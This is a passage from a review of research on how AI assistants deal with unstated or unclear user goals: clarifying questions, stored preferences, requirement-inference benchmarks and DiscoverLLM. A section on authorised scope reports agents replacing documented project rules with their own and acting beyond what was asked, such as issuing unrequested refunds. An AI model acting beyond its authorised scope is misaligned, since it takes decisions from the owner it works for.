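| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Similarity gain, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
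| Similarity gain, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Allowing for differences between photographs, people answered 2.27 fewer questions with the trained assistant (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.82). The trained assistant's advantage in similarity, also adjusted for the number of questions answered, was 0.0337 for descriptions (0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for images (0.0045 to 0.0237).

These adjusted advantages are about twice the raw differences of 0.0173 and 0.0075. The adjustment compares rounds with the same number of answers, but people gave the trained assistant fewer answers, so the raw differences are closer to what a user would notice. The trained assistant's advantage remained statistically significant without the adjustment.

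Another model calculated the image similarities and nobody rated the pictures, so it is unclear whether anyone would see a difference of 0.0075. The shorter rounds are easier to interpret. People finished about a minute and a half sooner, even though they read and wrote more in total. They may have stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions were tiring. The researchers also relaxed their preregistered time limit for excluding participants, which affected three people.

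Both assistants asked a question on every turn until the person stopped them. The study shows that training improved the questions, but not that the assistant had learned when to ask one.

### Someone already knows the answer

Each of these methods needs a right answer before the conversation starts, since the reward depends on it:

| Method | Where the right answer comes from | What discourages needless questions |
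|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers recorded by annotators | A direct answer wins ties |
| Wu and colleagues | A finished article, working code or a maths solution | A charge for length |
| Li and colleagues | Answers and ambiguity labels in the dataset | A penalty for asking about clear questions |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | A full description of a photograph | A limit on the number of questions |

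This suits goals that the user knows but has not stated. Even then, most users know their goals less exactly than a simulated user who can look them up. The people in the photograph study could also check their goal, because the target stayed on the screen while they answered. None of these rewards would work for an essay writer who has not yet decided what the lesson was, because there would be no goal to compare the result with.

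The trained models are also all small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A much larger model might learn the same skills from fewer examples or need only a good instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tendency not to ask questions on AskBench suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but nobody has shown how much these methods would improve a 2026 frontier model.

### Stored profiles

An assistant can also find an unstated goal in what the user has told it before. Storing answers can make a question worth asking, because the user answers once and may benefit many times. In the breakfast example, asking about the food gained 0.05, less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. If the user orders three such pictures and always wants the same food, the answer gains 0.15 in total, which exceeds the penalty.

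Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built a system that uses sample requests to identify which preferences would matter, asks the user a few questions and turns the replies into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". It asks again only if its decisions become unusually inaccurate, and it keeps a revised rule only if that rule does at least as well as the old one on past decisions.

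Each test request had several acceptable actions, only one of which the user preferred. On one set of requests, the system chose the preferred action 83.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for models given no information about the user. A method that also asked questions but stored the transcript instead of rules reached 64.0%. On a harder set, the rules raised accuracy from 28.0% to only 47.8%. The system needs the user to report whether each decision was right, but these experiments used the datasets' labels instead.

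A model that has a user's preferences must still apply them well. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested this with 21 models on 10 tasks, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning. They gave simulated users preferences about how an answer should explain things, such as how much jargon it should use or how much empathy it should show. Each model answered in three conditions: without any information about the user, after a chance to ask up to five questions, and with the complete profile in front of it. An AI judge scored how well the answers fitted the preferences, and the researchers converted the scores to a common scale:

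normalised score = 100 × (score after asking − score without information) / (score with full profile − score without information)

Suppose a generic answer scores 3.0 out of 5 and an answer written with the full profile scores 4.5. An answer written after asking questions then has a normalised score of 20 if it scores 3.3, and −20 if it scores 2.7.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), the score was negative, meaning that attempts to personalise produced answers that suited users less well on average than generic ones. The 29% is a share of combinations, not of individual answers. Asking helped in the other 71%, but the best score was only 40.3, so no model got even halfway to what it could achieve with the full profile. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to score higher.

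Giving the models the full profile also reduced their accuracy. They answered 65.2% of the problems correctly without any information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking, so most of the loss occurred without any conversation. The loss was largest in mathematics, while performance on some social tasks improved. Li, Bose and colleagues conjecture that training on mathematics makes models rely on a few solution methods, which may not suit a user who wants a different kind of explanation.

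These models were from 2025 or earlier. Language models wrote the users' preferences, and when the researchers checked 20 scenarios, the choice of which preferences were relevant matched the majority view of three annotators only 61.5% of the time. Some answers may therefore have lost points for ignoring preferences that real users would not have had.

Even an accurate profile may not apply to the next request. Li, Bose and colleagues describe a user who wants technical terms when studying for a medical exam but plain language in an emergency. Stored rules are more useful for preferences that recur in the same form, such as liking cold drinks. The essay writer's brother may be relevant to only one request, and unless the writer has mentioned him before, the assistant will have to ask.

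## Requirements the user does not know about

Asking the user doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer. In the payment example, the shop owner hasn't noticed that timed-out payments usually go through. A coding agent could find this out from the shop's request logs before it writes the retry module.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues distinguish stated, true and inferred requirements. Stated requirements are what the user's instruction asks for, so they are limited by the user's understanding. True requirements are whatever the work must satisfy to succeed, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, based on the instruction and on what it finds in the project.

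The owner's stated requirement is that the shop should try again after a time-out. The true requirements also include charging each order exactly once. The outcome is a product:

outcome = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is 1 if the finished work meets that true requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A module that retries perfectly but charges twice therefore scores 1 × 0 = 0.

An agent can discover a missing requirement by investigating the project. Otherwise it delivers faulty work, and the user sees the consequences and mentions them in the next instruction. The module can end up correct either way, but if the agent waits for the user to notice, some customers will have paid twice. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it meets every true requirement while the user's instructions still leave some out.

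### TiGanEval

The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The user's first instruction covers one requirement in half the tasks, none in 39% and two in the rest. The agent can find the others in the code or records of past runs, or by running experiments.

When the agent submits its work, a program privately checks the five requirements. If any fail, the simulated user (played by GPT-5.6-Terra) learns of one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The user never sees the list of requirements. The agent may ask the user questions. If the user doesn't know the answer, they say so and tell the agent to find it in the project. The agent can submit up to four times.

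Liu and colleagues also gave each model the complete specification and a single submission. In a further version, they gave it the partial instruction and told it to do only what the user explicitly requested. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements:

| Model | Full specification | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four submissions | Literal, first submission |
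|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 18.8% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol completed 41 of the 64 tasks with the full specification. With the partial specification, it completed only 7 on the first attempt and 19 within four attempts. The eight strongest models, none of which was a Claude or Gemini model, had first-attempt completion rates with the partial specification that were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than their rates with the full one.

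The drop looks smaller when requirements are scored individually instead of all-or-nothing. Sol met 88.8% of individual requirements with the full specification and 48.8% with the partial one, so it kept more than half of its per-requirement score but only about a sixth of its complete successes. The stricter measure seems right for the payment module, since a shop can't use a module that charges customers twice, even if it meets four other requirements.

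Software tasks were much easier than research tasks. Sol completed 17.5% of the software tasks on its first attempt and 47.5% within four attempts, but it never completed a research task from the partial instruction. Liu and colleagues explain that a missed software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program, whereas a research requirement, such as a suitable control, can be missing without causing any error.

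They also tried a plan mode, in which the agent first investigates without editing anything, writes a plan and then carries it out. They tested this on three models but not on Sol:

| Model | Requirements met, normal | Requirements met, plan mode | Complete successes, normal | Complete successes, plan mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
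| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 21.9% |

Luna's gain with plan mode may be due to chance, because Luna averaged 44.7% over three repeated runs without it. DeepSeek's loss is less likely to be chance, because its repeated runs varied by little more than a point. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. These results come from one simple plan mode, so a better one might still help.

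### Evidence the agents already had

Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts at the partial tasks and gave each one a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| Replayed a past run that showed the fault, but made no effective change | 21 |
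| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| Broke something that had been working | 4 |
| Broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The total of 72 partly reflects how the researchers built the tasks. They made sure the project contained evidence for every requirement, so most failures by a competent agent will involve mishandling some of that evidence. The breakdown is more informative, because it shows that in 21 attempts the agent had run the right check and the fault was in the output, so more searching would not have helped.

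In one task, two models used the same feedback differently. The owner wanted a nightly check for servers whose settings had changed, and complained after the first submission that the log had several entries for one continuing problem. Luna's first submission had met one of the five requirements. After the complaint, Luna looked up how the project identifies its records and adopted those rules, which fixed the duplicates and also met a requirement the owner had never mentioned. It met all five by its fourth submission. Sol started with two, fixed the duplicates the owner had reported, and then broke the same rule in another way. It later resubmitted unchanged files twice and never met more than two requirements.

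Across the eight strongest models, 40% of the faults users reported were still there two submissions later. The same models met 84% of the requirements behind those faults when they had the full specification, so they were mostly capable of doing the work but had trouble inferring the general rule from a complaint.

### How closely the tasks resemble real projects

The gaps in TiGanEval are synthetic. AI agents took fully specified tasks, decided what a plausible owner would misunderstand, and removed the rest from the instruction. Human experts then reviewed every task and repaired those in which the evidence didn't point to a single correct behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents use sufficient evidence, but gives little indication of how often real projects contain it. The SWE-chat sessions suggest that agents could often have anticipated later requirements, but the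 evidence in those sessions included errors from the agent's own work.

The simulated user is also simpler than a real one. Its messages were reliable (96% of 150 regenerated messages conveyed what the user had observed and nothing else), but a real owner might explain a belief only in part, or mention a new requirement before anything breaks. The 29.7% figure also does not account for the harm from failed submissions, each of which could cost a real shop money.

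The assumption that requirements are fixed before work starts is harder to defend in general. It fits the rule against charging twice, which almost any shop owner would accept. It fits less clearly for the nightly check, where a problem that disappears and comes back must get a new log entry. The project's records show that the system works this way, but another owner might reasonably prefer to reopen the old entry. An agent that infers a requirement from past practice can't always tell whether the practice is necessary or only a habit that the owner may want to change.

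### Agents that can ask a person

Other benchmarks study gaps that a person can fill. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) reverses TiGanEval's main condition by requiring that the agent be unable to work out the missing information from the project. It includes 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five inserted gaps. For example, a database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines "quick". The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated colleague, who supplies the answer only if the question targets one of the gaps.

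The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about) with precision (the share of its questions that targeted a gap):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. On the database tasks, three of the models did as follows, where success means a correct result in at least one of three attempts:

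| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |

Much of the drop follows from having several gaps per task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's result. None of the models reached 10% on the software tasks. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, suggests that models have strong expectations about ordinary programming and so make confident assumptions. In a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first with 27.7% across both kinds of task.

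Agents often have to start work before they can identify what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. They also report that training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on Ask-F1, improved both its questions and its success rate.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that exploring the code first also leads to better questions. GPT-4o shortened 500 detailed reports of software faults, while a simulated user kept the originals. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and obtained only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. By analogy, the shop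 owner could say whether a customer may ever pay twice, but probably not how the payment company identifies a repeated request.

The models were worse at noticing that a report was incomplete. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When it was told that asking was critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the test's three prompts, though it did when Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory. They counted questions only in the first three turns, so the test could miss an agent that explores for longer and then asks.

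Model families also differ in how often they ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked and, in brackets, how many percentage points the tool added to its success rate:

| Model | Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) |
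|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32.0) | 87% (+6.5) | 81% (+22.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32.0) | 79% (+5.9) | 11% (0.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26.0) | 18% (+4.8) | 12% (+4.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21.0) | 32% (+4.2) | 0% (−1.0) |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models ask too few. An AI judge found over-asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, compared with 8% and 12% for the two Gemini models. The evidence that GPT-5.2 over-asks is strongest on MCP-Atlas, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained just as much with fewer questions. In code repair, however, GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the other models and was the only one to gain much from asking. The evidence that the Gemini models under-ask is weaker, because the judge also found under-asking in 21% of GPT-5.2's attempts with questions, compared with 27% and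 31% for the Gemini models.

These tendencies don't seem to be stable features of a model family. In HiL-Bench, which tested newer models on tasks where many of the gaps appeared only during the work, GPT-5.4 was the one that asked too little, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many poorly aimed questions about databases. The prompt also affects how much a model asks. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. The extra questions raised its average progress on the tasks by about nine percentage points, but whether that justifies the interruptions depends on the user and the task.

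### Inference and authorised scope

An agent that looks for true requirements will sometimes do things the user didn't ask for, and TiGanEval gives some reason to accept this. When Liu and colleagues told the eight strongest models to follow instructions literally, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points fewer requirements at the first submission. On the nightly check, Luna failed even the one requirement that the owner had stated, because part of its meaning was in the project's code. However, the literal prompt was an extreme version of staying within scope. Under it, agents had to leave unrelated defects alone even if fixing them would improve the project, and they could not replace the owner's method with a better one. The comparison shows that agents meet fewer requirements when they refuse to infer anything, but an agent could respect limits without going that far.

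There is also a good case for caution. The most common failure in the audit was an agent replacing a documented rule with its own, so agents that act more freely on their inferences will also act on more wrong ones. Even a correct inference doesn't settle what the agent may do about it. For example, the shop's logs suggest that some customers have paid for orders the shop believes have failed. The agent could make the new module check for an earlier charge, which is part of building a retry module that works. It could also start refunding customers, which may be kind, but the owner never asked for that.

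OpenAI requires agents to stay within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which would probably allow the check and forbid the refunds. Many cases are less clear, such as changing the shop's time-out setting so that fewer payments need a retry. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model, though better at finishing tasks, was worse at staying within its authorised scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

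Liu and colleagues recognise the limit, since they describe agents as correcting a user's mistaken proposals "within the authorized scope". But their score counts only the five requirements and has no separate penalty for unrequested work. They suggest using the same method to create training tasks. Training on that score alone could make agents better at finding requirements without teaching them to avoid unrequested work.

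An owner who doesn't know whether the payments went through can still say whether the agent may issue refunds. The benchmarks that test agents on asking questions give them little reason to request such permission. In HiL-Bench, a question that matches none of the planted gaps is answered with "irrelevant question" and lowers the agent's precision. In LHAW, the simulated user tells the agent to use its best judgement.

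## Goals that take shape during the conversation

Someone writing a personal essay may not yet know what tone it should have, and an assistant can't look that up in any record. If the assistant asks "what tone do you want?", the writer will have no answer or will make one up on the spot. People in this position often find out what they want by reacting to drafts. Kim and colleagues trained models to help them do so, while Jo and colleagues argue that showing a draft too early can do harm.

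### A simulated user who can't say what it wants

DiscoverLLM, Kim and colleagues' training method, uses a simulated user whose goal is represented as a set of trees. Each node is a requirement, and the nodes below it are more specific. To build the trees, a language model lists the distinctive features of a finished piece of work, such as a story. It then rewrites the list in more and more general terms and arranges the results into a hierarchy. An average piece yields five or six trees with about 27 requirements in total. The simulated user starts with a few top-level requirements, which it mentions in its first request.

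This small tree for a poem is adapted from one of their examples:

- The poem includes an animal
  - The animal is a pet
    - The pet is a cat
    - The pet is indoors

Each requirement is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and the user can discover it only after discovering the one above it. The user can state a discovered requirement plainly and hint at an emerging one. If all the unmet requirements are undiscovered, the user can say only that something feels wrong.

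The simulated user discovers a requirement at once if the assistant's draft meets it or the assistant explicitly asks about it. A near miss, such as a dog when the user would prefer a cat, can also help the user discover the requirement. Each near miss adds 0.25 to a running score. When the score passes a threshold, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1, the requirement moves up one state and the score resets to zero.

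Suppose the threshold for "a pet" is 0.4, and the user asks for a poem with an animal in it:

| Turn | Assistant's response | Effect | What the user can say next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A poem about a wolf | One near miss for "a pet" (score 0.25) | The animal feels wrong, but they don't know why |
| 2 | Three openings, about a fox, an owl and a bear | Three more near misses (score 1.0), so "a pet" is emerging | Perhaps something more domestic |
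| 3 | A poem about a dog asleep in a kitchen | The user discovers "a pet" and "indoors" | The setting is good, but the animal still isn't right |

If the assistant now asks "What kind of pet?", the conversation stalls because the user can't yet answer "a cat". Asking "Would you prefer a cat?" works because the user only has to recognise the answer in the question.

The reward for each response is

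reward = newly discovered requirements − min(0.001 × tokens beyond the first 250, 1)

The third response uncovers two requirements. If it is 400 tokens long, the penalty is 0.15 and the reward is 1.85. The penalty never exceeds 1, so uncovering one requirement always offsets it.

To produce training data, Kim and colleagues had two OpenAI models reply to the simulated user at every turn, one of them with instructions to explore ideas with the user. The conversation continued from the reply with the higher reward. They used the resulting conversations for instruction tuning and the pairs of replies for DPO. They also trained one model further by reinforcement learning on the reward itself.

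### DiscoverLLM in simulation

The main measure, the discovery score, is the share of hidden requirements the user has discovered after five turns, adjusted for difficulty. It excludes requirements that every model or no model uncovered. Suppose at least one model uncovers each of 15 requirements, and every model uncovers the same 5 of them. A model that uncovers 9 then scores (9 − 5) / (15 − 5), or 40%. The scores therefore compare models with each other rather than measure the share of a user's whole goal that was uncovered.

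Kim and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

| Model and task | Untrained | Prompted to help users explore | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
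| Llama 3.1, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 51.6 |

In creative writing, the best Qwen3 version also used about 2,050 tokens per conversation, compared with 3,410 for the untrained model. Llama gained nothing in technical writing. Kim and colleagues explain that the articles in that task share conventions that a draft must meet first, and that the trained model varied them too much. The last column slightly overstates the benefit of training, because it shows the best of three or four trained versions, chosen after the results were known, and the winning version differs between rows.

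The final texts improved less than the discovery scores. Qwen3 wrote a finished piece at the end of each creative-writing conversation. An AI judge found that the untrained model's pieces met 30.4% of the most specific requirements, and those of the best-scoring trained version met 33.7%. This measure also leaves out requirements that no model met.

The models' behaviour helps explain the scores. Kim and colleagues had a language model label each Qwen3 turn in creative writing as divergent (offering several options or asking questions) or convergent (working on a single version), then examined runs of three turns. The untrained model was convergent throughout 91% of these runs, so it kept revising one story while the user kept saying that something was off. Instruction tuning alone made the model too divergent, with 43% of runs entirely divergent. The best version mixed divergent and convergent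 turns. A user sometimes needs to see one option developed before noticing what is wrong with it.

Models that mainly asked questions did badly, including the prompted Llama and Wu and colleagues' CollabLLM. But part of this result is built into the simulation, because its user cannot answer an open question about something it hasn't discovered. DiscoverLLM stayed ahead when a language model from another company simulated the user, but those tests kept the same limit on what the user could answer. A better check used CollabLLM's own simulated user, which knows its goal from the start. There too, the DiscoverLLM version of Llama wrote documents closer to the target than CollabLLM or the untrained model did. The training therefore seems to generalize beyond one simulator.

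### DiscoverLLM with people

Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3. Participants chose a topic from a list and exchanged at least eight messages with the model. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% with DiscoverLLM, 80% with the untrained model and 72% with the prompted one.

Kim and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but with 25 people in each group, these percentages would mean 21, 20 and 18 people. DiscoverLLM's lead over the untrained model would then be one person, which is no evidence of a difference. Kim and colleagues also report that people using DiscoverLLM were more satisfied with the finished writing on average and spent less time on it, and that its ratings were already higher after three turns. These results all favor DiscoverLLM, but the study is too small to settle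 whether the gains in simulation carry over to people.

Prompting raised Qwen3's discovery score in creative writing, but the prompted model had the lowest share of high ratings. Two people could account for the gap between it and the untrained model, so this may be chance. Another possible reason is that some participants felt the prompted model wasted time before starting on the task, though others said its options gave them ideas. With the simulated user, the only penalty for delaying a draft is a small one for length.

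Participants praised DiscoverLLM for anticipating what they were thinking, though some found its options overwhelming or rather standardised. One complained that the model deleted an idea when asked to adjust it. The reward somewhat encourages long lists of options, since each item is another chance to hit a hidden requirement and the first 250 tokens are not penalised.

The study also tested an assumption behind the trees, that users never abandon a requirement once they have discovered it. A language model flagged possible reversals, and the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed only four in 75 conversations, including a switch from free verse to rhyme. The assumption seems reasonable for a short writing session, although someone who returns to an essay a week later has had more time to change their mind.

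### Picking out the task a user has in mind

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 newer models work out what a vague user wants. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is a fixed task and the user's idea of it, which starts out vague and develops during the conversation. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn it can reply or start work, and in a separate thread it ranks 15 possible tasks.

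In one example, the task is to buy a toy excavator for a small child. In the most abstract request, the user asks only for something to keep him busy. In the middle version they ask for a fun toy that will hold his attention, and in the concrete version they mention a little boy who loves construction vehicles. The table shows how often models given an abstract request ranked the right task first when they started work. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

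| Model | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 15.8% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 53.9% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Average of 14 models | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

The GPT-5.4 models started work after one or two turns on average, whatever the task. The small Qwen3.5 model took six to nine turns but did only slightly better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, so a longer conversation isn't enough. All 14 models did about equally well at shopping tasks with complete instructions but differed widely in how well they identified the product a vague user wanted, so being good at the task isn't enough either. Dai and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which may have lowered the scores.

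Fifty people also played the assistant, with five products and concrete requests. They identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model on the same products and around 25% for a typical one. The human figure isn't comparable with the 22% to 32% averages, which come from abstract requests. The 11-point lead over the best model is uncertain because it is only a little larger than its standard error of about 9 points (the standard errors are 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for the model).

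In a follow-up test, the models read conversations that people had conducted and then guessed the product. Their median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could interpret a good conversation about as well as people could, but they were worse at conducting one.

Reinforcement learning on shopping tasks helped the small Qwen3.5 model somewhat. It found the right product 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%, and the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%. Most of that drop came from cases the model still got wrong but was now uncertain about. This uncertainty is useful if the shopping assistant then shows the user several options instead of buying one.

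These experiments have the same limit as DiscoverLLM, in that the right answer exists before the conversation starts. When Dai and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people, the assistants scored about the same (40.9% with people and 42.0% with the simulation), but those people were describing a task they had already completed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce an abstract goal in a real person, so the low scores on abstract requests depend entirely on how well the simulator imitates someone who is unsure.

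### The Fantasia argument

Jo and colleagues think that even an assistant that is good at drawing out goals may be aiming at the wrong thing. They name the problem after the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In complex tasks, people often start with an abstract aim and make it concrete as they work.
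2. They still tend to phrase their requests as instructions to carry out.
3. Assistants respond with finished work, which settles choices the user has not yet considered.
4. The user then has to spend time revising the result, or accepts something worse than they would have reached by thinking it through.
5. Clarifying questions don't solve this, because they assume that the user already has the answers.
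6. Training should therefore also decide which choices the assistant makes and which stay with the user.

Premise 1 has good support for writing and design, where studies found that people revised their goals as they worked. Jo and colleagues offer several explanations for premise 2: people prefer quick results to slow planning, don't know what kinds of help an assistant could give, and find some of their aims hard to put into words. The products also contribute, since a single text box encourages one-off requests. Under a subscription, each further prompt feels free, so users have little reason to think first.

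The evidence for premise 3 is also decent, since models in several tests answered before they had the information they needed. Premise 5 is broadly fair to the methods that reward an assistant for recovering a known answer. DiscoverLLM is a partial exception, because its simulated user often can't answer and the assistant has to offer something to react to, but its tree of requirements still exists before the conversation starts.

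The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least evidence behind it. After reading a finished draft, the essay writer might settle for a story about a failed exam. They might equally realize within a minute that they want to write about their brother, which they might not have realized in an hour of planning. The argument needs evidence that people who receive a draft early end up worse off, by their own later judgement, than people who receive it late.

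The conclusion also contains a value judgement. Someone who wants a limerick for a birthday card may be glad to leave every choice to the assistant, and it isn't obvious that they should make any themselves. The assistant that Jo and colleagues propose would allow for this, since people could start at any stage of a task.

That assistant would first identify the kind of task and its usual stages, then infer which stage the user has reached and respond accordingly. For an essay, it might offer different angles on the story at the start, an outline later and a full draft only after the main decisions. The interface would show the inferred stage and let the user go back. Jo and colleagues have not built the assistant, and they acknowledge that stages are hard to infer. A request to solve a maths problem looks the same whether it comes from a student who needs to learn the method or an engineer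 who just needs the answer.

### Three failures and their proposed measures

Jo and colleagues describe three ways in which such an exchange can go wrong. In premature execution, the assistant does the work before the user has formed a goal. Anchoring occurs when an early output has too much influence on what the user thinks afterwards. False satisfaction means that the user is pleased with the result at first, although it doesn't serve their longer-term aims. They propose a formula for each, which in simplified form are:

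premature execution = sum over turns of (commitment × (1 − clarity) × later revision)

anchoring = weighted sum over turns of similarity(final text, assistant's output at that turn)

false satisfaction = max(satisfaction at the end − satisfaction some time later, 0)

Commitment is how firmly the assistant settles on one version, and clarity is how clear the user is about their goal at that point. Both range from 0 to 1. If the assistant writes a full essay (commitment 1) for a user with a clarity of 0.2, and the user then spends 30 minutes revising it, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.2) × 30 = 24. If the user's clarity had been 0.9, the same revision would have scored 3.

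Nobody has yet tried these measures on real conversations. The measure of premature execution depends on revision, so a user who gives up and submits the first draft scores zero, even though settling for a poor draft is one of the outcomes that Jo and colleagues most want to prevent. The measure of false satisfaction is also flawed, because satisfaction can fall for reasons unrelated to the assistant. For example, an applicant may think less of their essay after the course turns them down.

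The anchoring measure will be high whenever the assistant writes a good draft and the user keeps it. It will also be fairly high if the user ignores the draft, since both texts cover the same subject. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a way to account for the similarity that comes from a shared subject. People responded to a short story, some with an AI suggestion and some without, and the analysis compared both groups' responses with that suggestion. If the average similarity were 0.80 for people who saw it and 0.70 for people who didn't, only the difference of 0.10 could be due to the suggestion. We still couldn't tell from that difference whether the influence was bad for the writer.

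### When to draft and when to find out more

An assistant that holds back to protect the user's choices can also hold back too much. Jo and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to make as small as possible:

expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of finding out more

The first part includes later harm to the user as well as a poor answer. The second includes the user's impatience and is weighted by λ. Suppose that drafting at once has an expected loss of 0.4, while asking first lowers this to 0.1 but adds a burden of 0.2 in the user's time and patience. Asking first is then better if 0.1 + 0.2λ is less than 0.4, that is, if λ is below 1.5.

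This resembles the earlier formula for the value of a question, but with a broader idea of what can go wrong. It sets out the problem sensibly, but it can't yet guide training because nobody knows how to measure the first part. Jo and colleagues leave the choice of λ to developers and suggest it may need to differ between users. If a developer set λ very low, the assistant would ask questions even about simple requests, such as one for a birthday limerick.

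Responses to 11 invented requests about writing, studying, mathematics and coding illustrate both errors. CollabLLM and Star-Gate, two models trained to ask clarifying questions, responded to each request with and without background about the user. CollabLLM often did too much too soon. When a user with depression asked for help with procrastination, it moved quickly to standard productivity techniques. Star-Gate often asked irrelevant questions. When a user wanted to improve a paragraph about a girl who plays football, it asked about the user's social life.

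The examples make the two errors easy to recognise, but they are weak evidence of how common the errors are. The researchers wrote the requests and judged the responses themselves, without scores or real users. Some of their judgements are also debatable. Jo and colleagues marked CollabLLM down for not teaching a beginner how to find mistakes like printing the wrong variable, although it gave the beginner corrected code and an explanation. The comparison between responses with and without background is unreliable because some responses labelled as having no background mention facts that appear only in the background, such as that the user studies computer science.

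### Prompting, predictability and effort

One of three rival views that Jo and colleagues consider is that the remedy is to teach people to write better prompts. They agree that this often helps, but reply that people can't specify what they want in a prompt if they don't yet know. That is right about details such as tone, but people can learn habits that don't require a settled goal, such as asking for three very different openings before a full draft. Such a habit takes little effort and needs no new training method, though many people will never pick it up.

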